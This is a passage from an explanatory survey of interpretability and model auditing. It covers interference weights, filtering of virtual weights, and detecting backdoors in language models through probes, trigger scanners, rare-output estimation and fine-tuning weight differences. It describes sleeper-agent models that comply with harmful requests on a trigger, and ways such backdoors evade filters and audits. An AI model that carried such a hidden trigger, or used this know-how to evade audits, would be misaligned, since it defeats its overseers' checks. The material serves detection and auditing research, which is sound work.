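where s is the activation of the source (1 if the source is a token that is present and 0 if it is absent). A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. Suppose a weight of 2 raises the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001. Where its source is present, it contributes ½ · 4 · 0.0001 = 0.0002. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 contributes 0.08, which is 400 times as much.

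Helpfulness is the average rise in prediction error when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a weight that makes predictions worse. For a weight to one token's score, removal changes the error by

```
ln(1 − p_j · (1 − e^(−s·w)))  +  s·w  (only where j is the correct next token)
```

With w = 2 and p_j = 0.01, removing the weight raises the error by 1.99 when j is correct and lowers it by about 0.009 otherwise. At that probability, the weight helps overall if j is correct in more than about one in 230 cases.

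Effectiveness and helpfulness both require text to calculate. Turner, Wu and Batson calculated effectiveness for every virtual weight, using about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but it takes far more computing for weights that don't lead straight to a next-token score, so they estimated it for samples of weights over a billion tokens.

### A word that no one would write

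The model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN" it correctly predicts "E", though none of the three paths through the model ranks "E" first:

| Path | Token it favours most |
|---|---|
| Directly from the current token and its position | " Mrs" |
| Through attention | "ely" |
| Through the MLP | "ATION" |

All three give "E" a fairly high score, which is enough to make it the prediction. But the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. The second part of the helpfulness formula therefore never applies, and the first part is always negative for a positive weight. So whenever this weight changes the predictions, it makes them worse. Turner, Wu and Batson see no reason for it to be so large except that the tokens share 256 dimensions.

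Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list, with about a thousandth of the top score. "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other top weights also went to plausible upper-case endings.

This is strong evidence that a trained language model contains large interference weights. The weight runs from one token to another, so a badly chosen feature can't explain it. Counting token pairs in the training text was enough to prove the weight harmful, without recording any activations, but ranking "E" near the top required the model's probabilities on that text.

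### When size is a good guide

Large weights are sometimes reliable. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the scores of the East Asian full stop and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". Ranking by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. A reader could probably have trusted these weights without data, since so many of them affect the same kind of token.

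Another feature responds to newlines, mostly in blocks of code that declare one variable after another. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches it through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. When one goes up by 1, the other goes down by about 0.99. Their sum is at most about 30% of what the feature needs to switch on, so the large weights alone are weak evidence that the feature tracks how far into the text it is.

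Attention to earlier code switches the feature on, and it supplies about the same input at newlines as at other white space. The feature responds differently to the two because tokens for other white space have strong negative weights, which raise the amount of attention input the feature needs. The newline's own weight is small and easy to miss. For example, if attention supplies 5 and the feature switches on above 3, a newline with a direct weight of 0.1 brings the total to 5.1, so the feature switches on. A space with a direct weight of −4 brings the total to 1, so the feature stays off.

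Someone with only the weights could see that position reaches the feature by two routes. To see that the routes cancel, they would also need to know where the heads attend, which depends on the text. Turner, Wu and Batson measured where the heads attend on 271 passages.

Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. For the weights from "IN" to the next-token scores, the median weight is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the largest. Effectiveness is a better guide than size. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective did almost nothing, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. But harmful weights can still rank fairly high. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, ranking by effectiveness moved some irrelevant Arabic tokens down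 the list but left harmful weights scattered among the helpful ones.

### How many weights are left to read?

If most virtual weights are useless, perhaps people could discard them and read the rest. Turner, Wu and Batson removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the prediction error on new text. Guessing evenly among all tokens gives an error of 8.32 nats, and the full model gives 3.38.

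| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in error (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage. But removing 85% of the weights still leaves about 50 million. When only 1% were left, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model, the predictions were much worse.

The helpfulness scores suggest that a better filter wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average. Some of those effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but excluding them still leaves tens of percent of the sample. The table gives estimates of how many weights someone would have to keep in the whole model.

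| Weights to keep | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All that help on average | 47.6% | 158 million |
| Enough for 99% of the total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million |
| Enough for 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.4% | 8 million |

Even the last row's count of 8 million weights is nearly three times the original 2.9 million. That count is also optimistic, because it adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together may do more damage. Still, the larger set might be more valuable if people could understand its weights but not the original ones.

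Turner, Wu and Batson think the main problem is the choice of units. If the model sorts tokens by language or part of speech, for example, one connection between two groups might replace thousands between individual tokens. Parameter decomposition is another way to look for better units, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that nobody has tested whether it separates interference from intended connections in a network where it is already known which are which.

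### Features that never occur together

Larger models have far too many virtual weights to test individually, so researchers filter them by which features are active together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined the connections of 1,000 features from an 18-layer research model over about 150 million tokens. Many virtual weights joined features that were never active together, including a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. Turner, Wu and Batson attribute this finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original appendix reports it for the smaller research model. Ameisen and colleagues call the finding suggestive, because their sample could have missed the tokens on which some of these connections matter.

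Their filter, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), multiplies each virtual weight V by a measure of how often its source and target are active together:

```
TWERA = V · (average of s·t) / (average of t)
```

Here s and t are the activations of the source and target. If they are never active together, TWERA is 0, however large V is. For a feature that leads the research model to name a game, many of the largest raw weights came from unrelated concepts. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these and kept sensible connections, such as one to a feature for Ultimate frisbee. Work in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread still used TWERA in 2026 to rank the features that a given feature affects.

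The TWERA filter does more than remove misleading large weights. It also ranks some tiny virtual weights near the top simply because their features often occur together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the ranking then depends on the dataset. More seriously, TWERA can delete a suppressive connection because it works. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. If the suppression always succeeds, the two are never active together and the filter gives the connection a score of 0.

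Ameisen and colleagues also tried using data only to select features. They ran 10,000 addition problems to find which features were active, then read the raw virtual weights among those features. Most of the connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for answers ending in 5.

Learned filters may do better than any fixed formula. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained scores for all the virtual weights at once, by repeatedly keeping a random number of the top-scoring weights and adjusting the scores to reduce the error. They tested this on a toy network like one that Olah and colleagues used, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a known set of correct connections. The learned scores beat raw size, TWERA and how often features occur together. Removing the lowest-scoring weights made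 the network more accurate than keeping them all. However, the toy network has only 16,384 virtual weights, so this doesn't show that learned scores would make the 331 million readable.

### Is there a way to do this without data?

Interference can make a weight large, so size alone is not a safe reason to trust it. Comparing weights across networks may expose interference without activation data. Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks on the same task from different random starting points and compared their virtual weights. The useful weights were large and positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. People could make the same comparison for direct weights between tokens in two language models without running either model.

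This comparison needs a second model trained on similar data, which few people have for a large model. It also assumes that the two models arrange their features differently. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that whether they do depends on the data. When the input features were independent, networks with different starting points arranged them quite differently, with an average similarity of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The average rose to 0.88 when neighbouring features tended to occur together. Many features of ordinary text occur together, so two language models may share much of their interference, and anyone comparing them would then mistake it for something useful.

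For now, people who want to know which large weights matter on ordinary text need some data about ordinary text. This conclusion is narrower than "weights need data" because it covers only ordinary text.

### What a filter could hide

In the earlier network with three features in two dimensions, suppose output 1 is a warning signal that stops a machine if it exceeds 0.8, and features 1 and 2 never occur together in the recorded data. The weight of −0.5 from feature 2 to output 1 never changes that output on the recorded data, so a filter removes it. When both features are present, the filtered network predicts a warning signal of 1, which would stop the machine, but the real network gives 0.5 and the machine keeps running.

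The same could happen in the model that Turner, Wu and Batson studied. To remove 70% of the weights, they cut those with an effectiveness below about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token. A weight that changed the predictions by 0.1 nats, but only once in a billion tokens, would average 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token, so it would be removed. They measured the effect of removal on new text from the same collection as the training text, which is a fair test for ordinary use but not for strange inputs.

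There is good evidence that interference can matter on strange inputs. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in an input, after compressing the evidence into a narrow layer. They searched for adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that make a network give the wrong answer, and calculated the best possible changes from how the features overlapped. The two matched closely, with a similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where random changes scored 0. In these networks, the input weights directly show how the features overlap, so an analyst who dismissed the interference as noise would lose the information that predicts the attacks.

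Superposition was enough to make these networks vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues found that networks without it can be vulnerable too. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples in general.

Simplifying a network using ordinary data can also hide its abilities. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match nested brackets, then used training examples to compress part of the attention calculation to as few as four dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but often disagreed with it on unfamiliar ones, where the original was still almost always right. Another simplification, which made attention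 all-or-nothing without using any examples, also misrepresented the original's behavior, because it was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting.

Olah and colleagues think, without being fully convinced, that alignment research can probably ignore interference weights because they are by-products of compression. This view is reasonable if the worry is a goal that training rewarded, deliberately or accidentally, since the weights behind such a goal should have helped on the training data. It is less reassuring when an attacker can choose the inputs.

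Filtering also requires the auditor to have the training data. With only ordinary text, a filter gives a score of 0 to both an accidental connection and one that training built for a rare trigger. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that developers often release a model's weights without its full training data, and that backdoors by definition lie outside the ordinary data.

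An auditor would therefore do better to sort the weights by effectiveness than to delete any. The auditor could list the large weights with no measured effect separately and ask what input would make each one matter. In the one-layer model, about 16 million virtual weights had an effectiveness of exactly 0. If "utions" is typical, most of the large weights among them are accidents, and the auditor would need a way to find the few that aren't.

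## Can a behaviour be found before anything triggers it?

In the three-input network, the unit h3 outputs 0 on seven of the eight inputs, and on the eighth it makes the output jump to 5. An auditor would want to know about that jump before it happens. A large model could contain something similar, either because someone built in a backdoor or because it has a rare failure, an unintended mistake on inputs too unusual to come up in testing. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

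A researcher could record activations on a million ordinary prompts without ever setting off such a behaviour. But a silent unit can still give something away. ReLU turns every negative sum into 0, so the sum inside h3 contains more information than its output:

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Sum inside h3 | Output of h3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | −11.5 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | −10.5 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | −10.5 | 0 |
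| (0,0,1) | −1.5 | 0 |

These four recordings show that x1 and x2 each add 1 to the sum and that x3 adds 10. The sum on (1,1,1) must therefore be −11.5 + 1 + 1 + 10 = 0.5, which is above 0, so the researcher can predict the jump without seeing it. This works only if x3 is on in at least one recording, since otherwise the sums contain no information about x3.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a similar case in a language model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. A score based on activations picked out a prompt that was about Harry Potter but lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the backdoor. An auditor who saw that prompt would at least know to look more closely at prompts about Harry Potter.

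### What cryptography rules out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no efficient method can find certain backdoors, provided that some well-known problems in cryptography are as hard as researchers believe. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The company could keep a secret key that shows how to change any application very slightly so that the network approves it.

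The word "efficient" is needed because someone with unlimited time could find any backdoor by trying every input. That takes eight trials for the three-input network, but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 on-off inputs.

The theorem has separate parts for testers who can only see outputs and testers who have the weights:

| | Testers who see only outputs | Testers who hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
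| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier feature models, and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer |
| What testers have | Unlimited choice of inputs to try on the original and the backdoored model | The full network and its training data |
| What they can't do efficiently | Find even one input on which the two models differ | Tell a backdoored network from a clean one |
| What the proof assumes | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (Fourier features), or the planted clique problem is hard (ReLU) |

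(Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. The planted clique problem is to find a group of nodes, all linked to each other, that someone has hidden in a large random network.)

The result about outputs is very general and should worry anyone who relies on testing alone. The result about weights is much narrower. It covers two simple kinds of model and no transformers, so it doesn't show that backdoors in language models are undetectable to someone with the weights. It does rule out an efficient detector that works on every network. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it also limits what anyone can certify about adversarial examples, because a network in which every input has one could be impossible to tell apart from a network that has none.

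Nobody has proved these assumptions, but researchers still rely on them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) treats the theorem as valid and uses a related lattice problem as an example of something too hard to learn. The result about outputs holds if any secure signature scheme exists, so breaking a particular scheme wouldn't overturn it. The proof of the other result fails only if some algorithm can solve the underlying problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A smaller improvement would still make backdoors in networks of a given size easier to find.

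Kaneko also proved that a common kind of backdoor can't have this protection. In these attacks, the attacker influences the model only through the labels of some training examples, so the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this pattern. With an easy rule, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, and with a rule based on the lattice problem, both stayed at chance.

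This helps someone investigating an attack, but it is less useful to an auditor who has never seen the trigger, because the defender needs examples of the trigger. These usually come from earlier incidents or from people deliberately trying to break the model.

People can also weaken a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input. The defence works only if the user knows roughly how much a trigger changes an input, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it.

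### Detectors for language models

Most of the backdoors tested in language models are cruder than the ones in the theorem, and detectors often catch them. The best-known early result is from 2024, when researchers trained probes on "sleeper agent" models, which behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen prompt that makes the model misbehave would get a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't more than 99% of the time. The researchers built some of the probes from generic pairs of examples unrelated to the trigger.

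The probes used activations, and they worked because the trigger was already in the prompt. They could flag a backdoor in a deployed model before it did any damage, but they wouldn't warn an auditor who couldn't guess the trigger. *LoRAScan* (2026) presents a newer detector with the same limitation. It looks for activation spikes inside LoRA adapters and blocks the prompts that cause them. The paper tests it on 75 adapters for five model families, with backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse requests or write negatively.

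To find a backdoor before it is triggered, a detector has to come up with the trigger or find some other sign of the backdoor. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2026, relies on models memorising some of their training examples. The scanner has the model write text without a prompt, because the model may repeat one of the examples that taught it the backdoor. This requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The scanner's evidence comes from running the model rather than from inspecting its weights directly.

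According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, six models had backdoors that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of these models.

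These are some of the best results for finding triggers in advance, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even at a 1% false alarm rate, a scanner that caught 88% of backdoored models would raise about 11 false alarms for every real detection if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor.

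The scanner also depends on the trigger appearing in text the model generates. *Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this by generating 512 short texts from the Harry Potter model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. A model may be able to repeat a fixed phrase word for word, but this trigger was a theme and a tone, so there was presumably no single phrase to memorise.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that needs only a model's outputs. It feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt, so that the conversation drifts and may run into the trigger by accident. The study compared this with repeating the same prompt, on six models with backdoors:

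| | Answers fed back | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers found per attempt | 2.16% | 0.83% |
| False alarms per attempt on clean models | 0.17% (2 of 1,185) | 0% (0 of 1,200) |

Feeding answers back did better on four models and slightly worse on one, and neither method found anything on the sixth. The false alarm rate was 0.17% per attempt, and each model could have up to 200 attempts. If every attempt were equally likely to cause a false alarm, about 29% of clean models would have at least one after 200 attempts. However, both false alarms came from Llama-3.2, so some models may be much more prone to them than others.

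An auditor who has the original model as well as the suspect one can compare their weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) used this approach and flagged every backdoor it tested. For an auditor who has only the suspect model, the evidence so far supports scanning for fixed triggers, but not concluding that the model is clean if the scan finds nothing.

### Outputs too rare to sample

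Sometimes the auditor knows which output to worry about and needs to know how likely it is. Ordinary testing can't measure very small probabilities. In a test of 65,536 inputs, an output with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly never appear, and neither will one that is a billion times rarer, so the test can't distinguish them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, Alignment Research Center, 2024) compares ways to estimate such probabilities without testing billions of inputs.

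One approach is to search for inputs that cause the output and then correct for having searched. This method, called importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q in which the output is more common than in the real distribution p:

```
estimate = average over inputs x drawn from q of
           p(x)/q(x)  if x causes the output
           0          if it doesn't
```

Suppose again that x1 and x2 are each on half the time and x3 is on once in a thousand inputs, so the jump to 5 happens once in 4,000 inputs. If a tester switches x3 on half the time, the jump happens once in eight inputs. That is 500 times too often, so the tester counts each jump as 1/500. In 1,000 trials there will be about 125 jumps, which gives an estimated rate of (125/500)/1,000, or one in 4,000.

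Wu and Hilton tried two versions. The simpler one changes the odds of each token separately, using gradients to find tokens that make the output more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The other approach, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, records activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from them, so it doesn't need to find an input that causes the output. Their simple baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the highest score and the target token's score. Their main method splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that the parts are independent. It can then pair any first part with any second part, turning 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

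The unit h3 shows why the choice between them matters. Suppose that in 1,000 recordings, x1 and x2 are on together 250 times, x3 is on once, and all three are never on together. A bell curve fitted to the sums inside h3 gives the jump a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Pairing every value of x1 + x2 with every value of 10·x3 gives a million artificial sums, 250 of which are large enough to switch h3 on. That rate, one in 4,000, is correct if x3 is independent of x1 and x2. But if x3 is a fire alarm that comes on only when both heat sensors are on, the jump would happen every time x3 is on, or once in 1,000 inputs.

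Wu and Hilton tested the methods on language models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of artificial text, such as random Spanish tokens or strings of hexadecimal characters. For each model and kind of text, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each method 65,536 runs. They scored an estimate q of a true probability p with

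```
loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1
```

which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4, which is a sensible choice if the output is dangerous.

Both search methods did better than extrapolation by pairing, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Of the two search methods, the simpler one did better on smaller models and the random walk did better on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The rankings also varied with the kind of text.

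Search did better in these tests, but it fails when the right input is too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can work out the input from it. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if you treat the output as random: it is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A well-hidden backdoor could also make search fail, although treating the model's output as random would then probably give the wrong estimate.

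The experiments were also easier than a real audit in some ways. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the behaviour was always a single token. Before scoring each estimate, Wu and Hilton adjusted it with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. An auditor wouldn't have those true probabilities for dangerous outputs, and would have to hope that a formula fitted to more common outputs still worked.

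### Estimates without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since tried to do without samples altogether. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes the "matching sampling principle", which holds that for any kind of network, some method can use the weights and a short description of their structure to estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computing. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Testing for it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

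ARC calls such methods "mechanistic", though it has no formal definition of the word. The main idea is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, suppose a network takes 20 on-off values, giving 1,048,576 possible inputs. Its known structure suggests an average output of 0, but 100 tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until someone found a reason why the other inputs should also give 1. This caution makes sense for a model that may behave well only on the inputs its testers are likely to choose.

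An average can be calculated from weights alone. For example, if a unit computes ReLU(3·x1 + 4·x2), where x1 and x2 independently follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sum inside the unit has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The unit's average output is then 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.29.

Deeper in a network, the sums no longer follow exact bell curves and the units depend on one another. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* without running the network on any input. They track statistics called cumulants from layer to layer, including each unit's mean and variance, how pairs of units vary together, and similar measures for larger groups.

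The method was tested on networks with random weights and 256 units per layer, using inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The table compares its squared error with that of sampling when both use the same number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower than sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher than sampling when the method tracked groups of four |

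The method did even better on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output would pass a high threshold in networks with four hidden layers. With about as much computing as 5,695 samples take, its error was under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. That many samples would nearly always have given an estimate of 0. The method beat every other one they tried until the probabilities were almost 100 times smaller.

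This is one of the strongest results for static weight analysis, because reading the weights gave better answers than running the network. But in practice the method often takes longer than sampling, since ARC hasn't optimised the code for real hardware. More importantly, random networks haven't learned anything, so they contain no backdoors or hidden goals to find. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to problems such as counting the solutions of random logic puzzles, which also have no trained parameters.

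The other weakness of weight-based methods is that they do worse on deeper networks. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to improve on its algorithms. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible methods would not use sampling. The first full phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 units. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's August 2026 survey of the published entries, found that refined forms of sampling had beaten purely weight-based methods. ARC's own method, which tracks groups of three units, was 46 times better than sampling on networks with four layers, but only 1.3 times better on networks with 32, where it was also unstable.

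The published entry with the lowest error combined weight analysis with sampling. It used the weights to sort units into those that were almost always off, those that were almost always on, and those that could go either way, then used its samples on the uncertain ones. The contestants at the top of the leaderboard hadn't published their methods, so the survey can't show what worked best overall. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units for the next phase. These networks should suit weight-based methods better, because such methods improve as networks get wider.

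ARC's theory had a setback on 4 December 2026. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) had conjectured in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that a mechanistic method can always do somewhat better than sampling. They confirmed this for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle, that mechanistic methods can at least match sampling, is still open.

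### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its results on random networks to the first step of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The next step would be to update the estimate as training changes the weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that this is hard because the current method starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them, but training can make much more complicated departures important. The unit h3 is a small example, since a bell curve put the probability of its jump below 10⁻⁴⁰ when the actual probability was one in 4,000. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights, but only when training changed just the second layer.

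Even a perfect method for reading weights would need some data, since the weights don't show how often x3 will be on. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) accepts this and proposes learning about the inputs from samples and analysing the model mechanistically. Its argument is that training may have shaped the model to fool its testers, but nothing has shaped people's questions about homework or relationships to do so.

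The same essay raises a deeper problem for anyone who has only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so that no efficient reader learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network, analysing the weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. A developer could do that, but someone who downloads a model from a stranger can't. At best, they may be able to compare it with the model the stranger started from.

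## What did fine-tuning change?

Someone who downloads a modified model can often download the original too. Many open models were made by fine-tuning one of a few public models, which means training it further on new data. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 downloadable fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B in July 2025. Subtracting the original's weights from the fine-tuned version's gives the weight difference. It contains as many numbers as the model, but it should be easier to interpret because everything that fine-tuning didn't change cancels out.

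Suppose the three-input network originally computed only exclusive-or and had an idle third unit. Someone then trained in the jump to 5, and the training also nudged h1 slightly:

```
      original       fine-tuned        difference
h1    1  1  0        1.1  0.9   0      0.1  -0.1   0
h2    1  1  0        1    1     0      0     0     0
h3    0  0  0        1    1    10      1     1    10
```

The bias of h3 also changed, from 0 to −11.5. An auditor can find the new mechanism in the last column without understanding how the network computes exclusive-or.

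Real weight differences have millions of entries, nearly all of them nonzero, so researchers use singular value decomposition (SVD). It writes the difference ΔW as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

```
ΔW = σ₁·u₁·v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂·v₂ᵀ + ...
```

Each piece reads the input along v, writes along u, and has a size σ. Here there are two:

| Piece | Size σ | Writes along u | Reads along v |
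|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.10 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.10, 0.10, 0.99) |
| 2 | 0.14 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.71, −0.71, 0) |

The first piece is the new mechanism, in which h3 responds mainly to x3, and the second is the small change to h1. This difference is exactly the sum of these two pieces, so it has rank two. LoRA adapters have low rank by design. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-one adapter has 2,000 numbers to train instead of a million.

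SVD's pieces must be at right angles even when the behaviours they are meant to capture are not. If training adds two equally strong behaviours that respond to unrelated inputs and write along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the first piece writes halfway between them and matches neither. Parameter decomposition doesn't have this restriction. Bushnaq and colleagues compare it to an SVD that allows extra pieces and accounts for their effects on later layers.

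### Directions from weights, meaning from traffic

In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan apply SVD to the two matrices that write into the model's shared vector, one from attention and one from the MLP. They keep the 20 largest pieces of each matrix and use only the directions u. This step needs both sets of weights but no text.

They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and measure how closely each token's activations line up with each direction. They record the lowest and highest values so far for each direction and flag any conversation that goes outside that range. With n conversations in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low for a given direction is about 2/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this argument guarantees a false alarm rate below 1% only after about 256,000 conversations. In practice, the false alarm rate stayed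 at or below 0.7%.

The test covered nine kinds of backdoored model, which comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In seven of them, the monitor flagged at least 99.8% of triggered conversations. It flagged 93% in the eighth and 67% in the ninth, although the paper's text gives the range as 93 to 100%. The ninth kind's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better with rarer trigger words. On five models trained on poisoned feedback, it caught 99 to 100% of triggered prompts, while a simple measure of how far activations had moved from those of the original model caught 12 to 97%.

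The same directions also helped detect questions about topics that models had been trained to forget. The monitor flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of questions about hazardous biology and hacking in a model trained to forget those subjects. By changing activations along the directions, Zhong and Raghunathan recovered 77% of the second model's original performance on the biology questions and 39% on the hacking questions. The training had evidently suppressed much of this knowledge without removing it.

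Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three public models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each and had a language model summarise the ones that lined up most and least with each direction. Emoji came up in 2.3% of the summaries for Qwen and at most 0.2% for the others. When they gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which nobody had documented.

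Although the directions come from weights alone, interpreting them in these experiments required the conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an auditor can't discover a backdoor this way if the trigger doesn't appear in the sampled conversations.

### Traces on unrelated text

An auditor can also run both models on the same text and subtract their activations. These activation differences are linked to the weight differences, because changing a matrix by ΔW changes its output by ΔW·a for an input a. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses this link to learn changes to activations instead of weights. On average, this method came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.

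Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that the text used to compare activations need not relate to what the model learned. They took the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, recorded the activations in the middle layer of both models, and averaged the difference at each position. To interpret these averages, they inserted each one into a short prompt to see which tokens the model would predict, and they also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the first method produced tokens such as "stocks" and "investments". Under the second, the model recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

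The experiment used 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. An agent built on GPT-5 received the results and tried to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. A grader scored its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had the general subject right.

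| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 test prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

This is a big advantage over chatting with the model, though the agent identified the subject much more often than the details.

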